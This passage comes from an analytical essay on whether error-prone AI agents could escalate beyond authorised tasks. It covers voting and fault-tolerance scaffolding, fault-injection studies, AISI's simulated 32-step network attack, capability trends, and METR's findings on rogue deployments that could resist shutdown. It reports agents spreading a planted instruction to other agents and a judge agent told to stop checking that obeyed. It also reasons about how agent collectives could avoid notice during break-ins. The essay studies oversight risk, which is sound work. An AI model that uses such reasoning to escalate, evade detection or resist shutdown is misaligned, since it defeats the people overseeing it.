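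| Flash Crash | About 20 minutes | $862 billion in share value, mostly temporary | An automatic pause, then returning buyers |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million lost | People stopped the orders |

The two deletions and Flux's confusion fit the reply well, and the relay mostly does. The relay lasted nine days, but it recruited nobody, and it used only about as many tokens (60,000) as a dozen attempts at the benchmark tasks in the study by Kim and colleagues. The researchers had designed the test after an earlier scare, in which the agents' owner panicked at an apparently endless conversation and shut Flux down. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

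Knight Capital is only a partial example of runaway escalation. The router repeated one mistake at great speed, without each round causing a larger one, and the fault spread to the other servers only because people tried to repair it. But the case undermines the ceiling version of the brake argument, which assumes that serious harm requires steps that unreliable agents can't complete. The router caused serious harm with only market access, speed and the ability to send valid orders.

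The Flash Crash doesn't fit this pattern, because selling led to more selling and the trouble spread from futures to individual shares. Another episode in *Agents of Chaos* doesn't fit either. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory, then added an instruction to make other agents shut down. Ash tried to do so. Without being asked, it also sent the link to another agent, which extended the researcher's influence to that agent. The spread went no further, and a person was behind it, but Ash made it possible by not questioning its instructions.

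Failures and the harm they cause are probably also less visible than documented accidents suggest. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations seldom publicise their agents' failures, for fear of damaging their reputations. The record includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it leaves out cases such as a background script that nobody finds.

Whether people can end the harm quickly depends on who controls the agents. Knight could halt its own router, and Ash's owner could reinstall the mail setup. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Australian government, distinguishes agents run by a single organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A single organisation can shut down everything it runs. When agents from different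 organisations interact, the failure may be in the exchange between them, and no one organisation can halt both sides.

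## How far better scaffolding removes the failures

A collective can be more reliable than the agents in it. Engineers have known since the 1950s how to get reliable results from unreliable parts, and much of the scaffolding around today's agents uses the same methods. If those methods work well enough, they will keep many failures from ending an escalation.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

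In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes give the wrong output. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means 1 if nearly all of its wires carry a 1, and 0 if very few do. Faulty parts cause some wires in each bundle to carry the wrong value, so he added restoring units to reduce the number of wrong wires before the errors build up.

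The method has fairly low overhead. According to Gacs's *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, a circuit that would take N perfect parts needs on the order of N log N unreliable ones, so a circuit twice as large needs only slightly more than twice as many parts.

But the parts have to be reliable enough, because the units that correct errors also make them. Suppose a unit takes the majority of three inputs, each wrong with probability η, and then wrongly flips the result with probability ε. Its output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). If ε is 0.5%, the error settles at about 0.51% however many stages are chained together. If ε is one sixth or more, the error grows from stage to stage until the output is wrong half the time. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings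 because he had to assume more reliable neurons than he could expect in real brains.

### Voting on each step

The simplest version for agents is a program that gives each step to several copies of an agent and acts on the majority answer. If each copy is right with probability 0.9 and the copies err independently, the majority of three is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. With five copies, the probability is 0.991. These small gains compound to a large improvement over a chain of 50 steps.

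| Votes per step | Per-step success | 50 steps, independent errors | 50 steps, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.972 | 24% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.991 | 65% | 7% |
| 9 | 0.999 | 96% | 8% |

The per-step figures assume independent errors. In the last column, each copy is still right 90% of the time, but on one step in twenty every copy makes the same mistake. Voting can't fix those steps, so a 50-step chain succeeds at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting removes variance but not bias.

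The independence of agents' errors is therefore crucial, and it is easy to overestimate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) assumes independence partly because each copy of a model gets a different random seed. A new seed changes a model's random mistakes but leaves its systematic errors in place. The paper also spreads votes across models from different companies, which is a better reason to expect independence, although those models may share some systematic errors too.

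Voting also takes more attempts to reach the same reliability than retrying until an answer is known to be right. Three votes per step raise the 50-step chain's success rate to 24%, while three attempts per step raise it to 95% if the agent can tell when an attempt has worked.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took voting much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out a whole solution did well up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and then their success rate fell to zero.

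The researchers gave every move to a fresh agent. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with the next move and the new position. No agent saw a long history, so earlier mistakes in one could not mislead it, as they had misled the models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

For each move, a program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

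1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.9, accepting an answer once it leads by three votes gets 93% of 50-step chains right and takes an average of 3.7 votes per step. This is better than taking five votes on every step, because the program collects extra votes only where the agents disagree.

The program also treated any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format as suspect, discarded it, and asked again. Confused agents tended to write at length, and the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens.

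Before the full run, they measured how often various models got single moves wrong and calculated which would be cheapest. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and a lead of three votes. According to the formula, with an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two would complete all the moves only 35% of the time, while a lead of three would do so 99.9% of the time. In the full run, the system made every move correctly.

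The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of running the agents for s steps grows as s log s, as in von Neumann's result. But this holds only if the steps are small. At an error rate of 1% per move, having each agent work out 1,000 moves at once would make the same overall reliability more than 10,000 times as expensive, because two agents would almost never produce the same correct sequence.

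Some errors were correlated. When the researchers ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the researchers counted long and badly formatted answers. One move needed 18 votes. In the sample of wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the agents read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and thought disk 14 was on top, when it was disk 2. Voting fixed this only because the correct reading was still more common. If most agents had misread the list, extra votes would have made the wrong move more certain.

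### Why the puzzle suits the method

Meyerson and colleagues separate *insight*, working out what to do, from *execution*, doing it without slips. They supplied the insight in every prompt, so the experiment tests only execution. The puzzle makes execution unusually easy to repair in several other ways:

- Sixty or so characters describe the whole situation, so nobody has to remember anything.
- The moves are about equally hard, and the error rate stayed stable as the researchers added disks.
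- The correct move is known in advance, which let the researchers measure p and choose k before spending money on the full run.
- Two answers either match exactly or they don't, so a simple program can count votes.
- A wrong vote costs nothing, because no disk moves until the vote is over.

A break-in has few of these properties. An agent has to find out what the network looks like, some steps are far harder than others, and no one can measure p on a network before attacking it. Two good plans may look completely different, so it is not obvious which votes to add together.

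Besides the puzzle, the researchers ran a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, in which agents also voted on how to divide the problem into smaller ones. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of six-digit ones. With this method, people don't need to supply the steps, at least in arithmetic, where the steps have definite right answers.

The experiment refutes the strong claim that small errors must ruin any very long chain of steps. It shows much less about chains whose steps agents have to discover as they go.

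### What each repair fixes

Voting deals with random errors, but most of the coordination failures described earlier are of other kinds. Engineers have a fix for each of the main kinds.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Error compounding, confusion from long histories | A good way to divide the work |
| Voting | Random mistakes | Mostly independent errors, answers that can match |
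| Central checker | Wrong results that agents pass on | A checker that recognises the mistake |
| Shared memory | Lost or withheld information | Accurate entries |
| Planner and worker roles | Repeated work, deadlocks | A sound plan |
| Automatic tests | Mistakes that look plausible to a model | Tests that cover what matters |

Engineers can test how well repairs work by breaking something on purpose and watching whether the system recovers, a method called *fault injection*. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems, running each on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs by passing work down a line of specialised agents, which also share a store of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends wrong answers back for correction. Camel is two agents that shop online by talking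 to each other. The score was the share of tasks a system could still solve, out of those it had solved without the fault.

Systems with different structures tolerated different faults. When the researchers gave the agents an unworkable plan, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its successes because the judge sent the work back. MetaGPT kept 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, since one bad plan could halt the whole pipeline. When the researchers deleted essential information, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes because later agents could find the information in the shared store, while Camel kept about 67%. Duplicated and looping messages did almost no harm to MetaGPT because ordinary code filtered them out before any agent read them.

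Jia and colleagues attribute these differences to architecture, but some may come from the tasks. Each system did a different job, and an unworkable plan may matter more for writing a program than for reading a table. Fixing an error also doesn't always rescue the task. When agents used a tool incorrectly, the systems fixed every error they responded to, but in the worst case only about 61% of those tasks succeeded.

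The most serious faults were in the instructions. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, then put mistakes into the answers. The system kept 71% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, often checked the answers anyway, while GPT-5 followed the instruction. MetaGPT, given a similar instruction, kept none of its successes. The rest of a system may therefore depend on a single checker, and a better model doesn't help if something has persuaded it to stop checking.

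Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found more encouraging results. They made some agents introduce mistakes and compared three structures. The one in which a lead agent directs two others that also talk to each other lost 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. When agents could challenge one another and an added inspector corrected messages, the systems recovered from 96.4% of the errors in the best case. However, Kim and colleagues' comparison of architectures suggests that no structure will be best on every task.

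Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the failures they had catalogued. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) recounts that every framework they studied failed on between 41% and 87% of its tasks. Adding a check against the overall objective improved results by 15.6%, which is useful but, with failure rates that high, still leaves many failures.

Meiklejohn argues that failures between agents are the hardest to repair, because an agent has to work out what another needs to know, and better prompts don't teach it to do that. This seems too pessimistic, because a few lines of instructions recovered 38% of the loss in the puzzles Sun and colleagues used. But he also describes a failure that better communication would not fix. In Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments that divided each problem's information among agents, the agents contacted the right partners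 and exchanged the right facts but failed to combine them into a correct answer.

### Large software projects

Laboratory tests use small budgets and short tasks, so they may understate what scaffolding can do. In early 2026, two companies described groups of agents that worked for weeks on software that would normally require a team of people.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. Even at $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $1 million. Kim and colleagues found that messages crowd out reasoning, but they used far smaller budgets, so the finding may not apply at this scale.

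Cursor's first design failed. The agents coordinated through shared files, which caused bottlenecks and made them risk-averse, according to Plushcap's summary of the post. The company then divided the roles. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026). The number of lines measures how much the agents wrote, but it is weak evidence of how well the software works.

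This history somewhat supports the brake argument. An unplanned collective starts out much like Cursor's first design, with a shared place to write and nobody assigning tasks. It took people to replace that design with a better one.

But agents can sometimes manage without planners. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. No agent was in charge, and each one chose a problem and claimed it by writing a note in a shared folder. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux operating-system kernel, though it still relied on an existing compiler for some parts of the job.

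That worked while the agents had many separate tests to pass, because each failed test was a task that one agent could take. Compiling Linux, however, was one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler only a random selection. A failure then pointed to particular files, so the agents could work on different bugs.

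Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. Each agent could use the tests to check whether its change was right, and the tests also divided the work among the agents. A group of agents may need very little other coordination when a project has good tests, but without them, adding more agents may achieve nothing.

### Whether stronger models correct each other less

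Repairs that depend on agents checking one another may become less effective as models improve. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that stronger models check one another less. They reason that a stronger model gives more coherent and confident explanations, which the next model takes as good evidence, so the first opinion passes through the group unchallenged.

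To test this, they created 5,760 loan applications and gave each to four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents decided in turn, each seeing the earlier opinions. With small models, agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%.

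If this held for current models, a central checker made from the same model would be nearly worthless. The result fits what Shekkizhar and colleagues saw in October 2026, when no agent checked another's factual claim against a source. GPT-5's judge was similarly obedient in the fault-injection tests, although it had explicit instructions not to check.

These results call for caution, however, because the models were open ones with 3 to 72 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best, and the applications were artificial. High agreement can also mean that the models share the same view of a case rather than defer to one another. In Bajaj and colleagues' figures, changing the order of the agents moved approval rates by up to 59 percentage points for small models and by 21 or more for large ones, although they write that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale.

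Their second arrangement, in which four agents decided separately and a fifth acted as judge, gave the opposite result. The small model approved 95% of applicants with poor credit, while the large one approved 75% of them and 90% of those with good credit. So the stronger model was the better judge when it received independent opinions. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) also reports that groups of language-model agents withstand arbitrarily faulty members better than groups of traditional agents, and that giving more weight to the more credible agents helps further.

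Together, these results suggest that more capable models may correct errors well when the scaffolding keeps their judgements separate, but poorly when they read each other's opinions first, as agents do in an unplanned collective that shares everything on one message board.

### Where an escalation can tell right from wrong

All of these repairs need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The puzzle had a reliable majority, the compiler had tests and GCC, and Table-Critic had a judge. Whether agents in an unauthorised escalation could correct their own errors therefore depends on the feedback they get.

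Many technical steps give excellent feedback. A password opens an account or it doesn't, a script runs or crashes, and a copied agent starts or fails to start. An agent can try such a step repeatedly and see from the target computer's response whether it worked, so agents don't need to vote on the result. Other agents can also check the result themselves before building on it.

Agents get much worse feedback on whether anyone has noticed them. An agent that logs in with a stolen password learns that the password works, but not whether an administrator is watching the account or whether defenders planted the password as a trap. By the time it finds out, it may be too late to try again. Voting among copies of an agent could help only if most of them judged the risk correctly, and copies of one model would tend to overlook the same warning signs.

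Repeated attempts can also make this problem worse. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability a, and each failed attempt sets off an alarm that people act on with probability d. The agents then succeed before people stop them with probability

a / (a + (1 − a)d)

If a is 5%, the agents succeed 84% of the time when d is 1%, but only 21% of the time when d is 20%. The agents are equally unreliable in both cases, so the network is protected in the second case because somebody responds to the failures.

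Long-term plans get little feedback too. An escalating collective might have to choose which systems to enter, how quickly to grow or whether to deceive a particular person, and it may not see the consequences for days. Errors in these decisions are mostly errors of insight, which Meyerson and colleagues left out of their experiment. Such decisions are also the hardest to divide into small steps with matching answers.

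A runaway escalation may inherit scaffolding from the system in which it starts. Agents that go beyond their authorised task usually do so inside a system that already has shared memory, retries and a planner, and those keep working. Agents can also build their own repairs, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, and so can a person who wants an attack to succeed.

Some scaffolding makes escalation harder, though. Meyerson and colleagues point out that an agent that sees only one tiny step is easier to confine and audit, and that running several independent agents on each step makes it harder for them to collude. An agent that knows only the position of 20 disks has little information with which to plan a break-in. Shared memory and planners make escalation easier, because they let agents see more and pass on what they find. A checker can help or hinder, depending on what it checks. If it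 checks only whether the work is finished, it will approve work finished by an unauthorised method.

The objection is therefore strong against the brake argument's first premise, that compounding errors keep agents from completing long chains of steps. It is strongest for technical work with immediate feedback, including many of the steps in a break-in. It is weaker against the claim that agents would give themselves away or choose badly, because the known repairs don't supply the feedback agents lack in those cases. Unreliability may therefore still slow escalation if people are watching, and may still limit how far an escalation can go when it depends on stealth or long-term judgement.

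### Who has a reason to remove the failures

Companies are working to remove these failures for ordinary commercial reasons. The team that ran the million-step experiment works mostly at Cognizant, an IT services company, and hopes to apply the method to processes on the scale of whole organisations. Patel and colleagues work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. They claim that their voting system made agents 14,700 times as reliable in three business uses while cutting costs by 80%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the system works, because Lyzr was testing its own product, but they are good evidence that Lyzr thinks customers want more reliable agents at lower cost.

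This complicates the market check that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because companies that avoid error-prone agents will also pay to reduce those errors. They have no similar reason to pay for fixes that work only on authorised tasks. Retries, shared memory and automatic tests are general tools, so a collective that has them for writing software would still have them if it started on an unauthorised task.

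## Why reliability can improve abruptly

Steady reductions in errors can suddenly change what agents can do, because long chains of steps are so sensitive to small errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step. By the chain-length formula, raising an agent's per-step success rate from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps it has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693, but a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

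For a chain of fixed length, halving the error rate raises the chance of success to roughly its square root. A 25% chance becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 71%. The gain is never more than about 25 percentage points, so an agent that already succeeds fairly often improves gradually. The relative gain is much larger when success is rare. A 0.01% chance becomes 1%, a hundredfold increase, but a test of ten or twenty runs would probably not show it.

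The same change is easy to see in a large collective. An agent has a 0.01% chance of completing a 50-step chain when its per-step success rate p is 0.83, and a 1% chance when p is 0.91. If 700 agents attempt the chain independently, this increase in p raises the chance that at least one completes it from 7% to 99.9%. If they all make the same errors, the group does no better than one agent, and its chance rises only from 0.01% to 1%.

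### Thresholds for spreading and for correction

An instruction can keep spreading only if its reproduction number R is above 1. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right to act on an instruction and pass it to five others, and each step succeeds with probability p. Then R = 5p¹⁰, which reaches 1 when p is about 0.85.

| Per-step success rate | R with one attempt per step | R with a majority vote of three on each step |
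|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| 0.90 | 1.74 | 3.76 |

Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% raises R from 0.54, where every escalation dies out, to 1.74, where an escalation can grow until it runs out of agents. At p = 0.80, voting has almost the same effect without changing the model. The last column is a best case because it assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that a program can compare their answers. Still, an abrupt change could come from new scaffolding as well as from a new model.

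Raising R slightly above 1 changes the odds for a single escalation only a little. At R = 0.95, activity that starts from one agent always dies out eventually, and at R = 1.05 it still has a 91% chance of dying out. But with 50 independent starts at R = 1.05, there is a 99% chance that at least one keeps growing.

Under von Neumann's threshold for redundancy, a long chain of majority-voting units is useless if each unit flips its result by mistake at least one time in six. The chain's error rate settles at 31% if units make this mistake 15% of the time, and at 15% if they make it 10% of the time. Voting among agents has a similar threshold. When there is only one plausible wrong answer, adding agents makes the majority more accurate if each agent is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. A majority of 101 agents is right 84% of the time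 if each agent is right 55% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best public data on long chains of steps. It built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier paper on the same network, gave 14 hours.

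The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the researchers told the models to attack and gave them access to the network at the start. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The results therefore apply to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

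Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never completed the attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in three runs out of ten. AISI then tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, which completed the attack in six runs out of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI points out that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new model release.

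If all 32 steps were equally hard, the change from three to six would need p to rise only from about 0.963 to 0.984. That would cut the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%, an improvement that ordinary development might produce.

Ten runs are too few to measure the jump well. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs is 7% to 65%, and for six it is 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Reported counts also vary. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had completed two of ten runs, while AISI's later article gives three. The evidence that models went from never finishing to sometimes finishing is firmer, because Mythos Preview also improved on a second simulated network, which the first version never completed and the later checkpoint completed in three of ten runs.

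Some later steps were probably harder than the earlier ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run in its first test, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. If all steps had been equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean that the unfinished runs stopped after about 12 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which under the same assumption would imply a completion rate of about 22%, but it completed no runs.

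The open model GLM-5.2 is a clearer example. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

A single hard step can also produce a jump. If a model could do 31 of the steps every time and its success on the remaining one rose from 30% to 60%, it would again go from three completed runs in ten to six. If older models could not do the hard step at all, their improvements on later steps would not have increased the number of completed runs. Once a newer model could do the hard step, all those improvements would take effect at once.

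Spending more on tokens can also improve performance. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress*, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens and did not level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

Researchers debated jumps like these before agents could attempt such long tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets credit only when all n tokens of an answer are right, its score behaves like pⁿ, where p is its accuracy on each token, and rises sharply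 even though p rises smoothly. They were right that such a jump needn't reflect a sudden change inside the model. But a break-in also succeeds only if every necessary step does, so an agent's success rate at break-ins can jump even if its reliability at each step improves smoothly.

### The current trend in time horizons

METR updated its time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

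The old tasks had become too easy to measure such models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR called the suite nearly saturated and gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. AISI has the same problem with its shorter security tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time.

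METR has therefore added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. So the exponential trend holds for work that a program can check, but much less clearly for work that requires judgement.

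The more steeply success falls with task length, the more abrupt this trend is. If a task is four times as long as a model's 50% horizon and the hazard is constant, the model succeeds 6% of the time. Two doublings later, after about seven months, a new model succeeds 50% of the time. With the flatter curve that fits Claude Opus 4.5, success rises only from 31% to 50% over the same period. The flatter curve means that agents are more dangerous beyond their horizon today but improve more gradually. However, the curve is an average over many tasks, and success on a particular task could still change much faster.

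### The evidence for gradual improvement

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. According to iXBT's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two rates are similar, with no obvious jump.

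But steady growth on this index can mean exponential growth in the length of tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, about every 3.7 months.

Anthropic may also have sped up. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the index covers only tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds that much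 of the public gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

Whether this was one step or a new trend depends partly on which models we count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, people who see only released models will notice an acceleration late.

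The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues is better evidence for gradual change, because it found that consistency lagged far behind accuracy as new models came out. But its measure of consistency, (2q − 1)², where q is the agent's success rate on a task, can hide an abrupt improvement. When an agent goes from never doing a task to doing it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Gains in consistency on easier tasks can offset this drop, so the average may barely change even as the agent starts to do tasks it could never do before. The study supports the claim that agents are still undependable, but it is weaker evidence that their abilities are growing slowly.

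The strongest evidence comes from agents' everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

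If each task has a constant hazard, both increases mean that the hazard roughly halved in seven months. That is about half as fast as the latest METR trend. The longer tasks gained proportionally more, as the square-root rule predicts. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

Naam stresses that these agents fall far short of the benchmark figures. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from Epoch's index and METR's older data gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He blames this on benchmarks that favour tidy tasks a program can mark as right or wrong.

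This is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run a research laboratory by themselves. It is a weaker reason to doubt escalation, because many of the technical steps in a break-in are tidy in this way. An attacker who can make many attempts can also manage with a success rate well below 80%.

### How long a judgement of inability stays valid

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report mainly concerns rogue deployments, METR's term for sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going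 against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR judged that the agents could not withstand determined efforts by people to stop them. This gives little support to the claim that escalations end by themselves, because METR did not conclude that the agents' own errors would end a rogue deployment that nobody was looking for.

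We can estimate how quickly such a judgement goes out of date. Suppose a model completes some dangerous task once in 100 attempts, its hazard rate is constant throughout the task, and the horizon for that kind of task doubles every 3.6 months. The success rate reaches 10% after one doubling and 50% after about ten months. A model that starts at once in 10,000 attempts reaches 50% after about 13 months, only one doubling later, even though its initial success rate is a hundred times lower. At the slower pace implied by OpenAI's research tasks, the first model would take about 20 months to reach 50%.

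Small tests make the margin even more uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 26%, only one doubling away from 50%, would fail every run of a ten-run test about one time in 20. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a success. AISI puts the cost of one full run of its simulated attack at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 300 runs would cost about $25,000. That is affordable for a single test but less so for every checkpoint.

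Forecasts have gone out of date just as quickly. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. If the working week that Faisal reports is also a 50% horizon, models had reached roughly her 80th percentile by November, although on a different set of tasks. AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time on security tasks from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models substantially exceeded both trends.

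A judgement about one company's models is also weak evidence about open models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in security skills. If that gap held, open models would match the closed models of April 2026 between August and November, though AISI warns that open models may not repeat such a large jump. People can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it, so a brake that depends on models' inability has to hold for open models too.

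### Whether single steps could give warning

On AISI's simulated network, the number of steps completed gave some warning of coming success, while the completion rate gave none. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No model completed the attack in those 18 months, and the best run reached step 22. A forecaster who counted steps, rather than only completed runs, would have seen models getting closer and could have calculated from Opus 4.6's average of 16 that completed runs were likely soon.

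Measuring success at each step is most useful when every complete run fails. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of getting each of 32 equally hard steps right, so that it completes the whole chain 3% of the time. Ten complete runs would probably all fail, and evaluators would learn little about how close the model is to completing the chain. If they instead start the model at each step, with everything it would need from the earlier ones, ten attempts per step give 320 results. These would typically narrow the probability of success per step to between about 0.87 and 0.93, and the chance of completing the chain to between 1% and 11%.

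Starting a model partway through would also help explain a stall like GLM-5.2's. A model that fails a step even when it starts there probably lacks the skill, while one that fails it only at the end of a long run probably has trouble sustaining the work. The simulated attack would suit this test because, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, with progress scored as a model reaches each one.

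Such measurements can give warning only about steps that the evaluators thought to include. An agent that finds a shorter route can skip the steps on which its predecessors failed, and a group of agents that share their progress may finish a chain that no single agent can. The current simulated networks also don't test whether agents can avoid notice, which is the step where unreliability is most likely to matter. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses. Evaluators could then measure how often an agent's failed attempts alert someone, and whether this happens less often as models improve.

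## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of the argument

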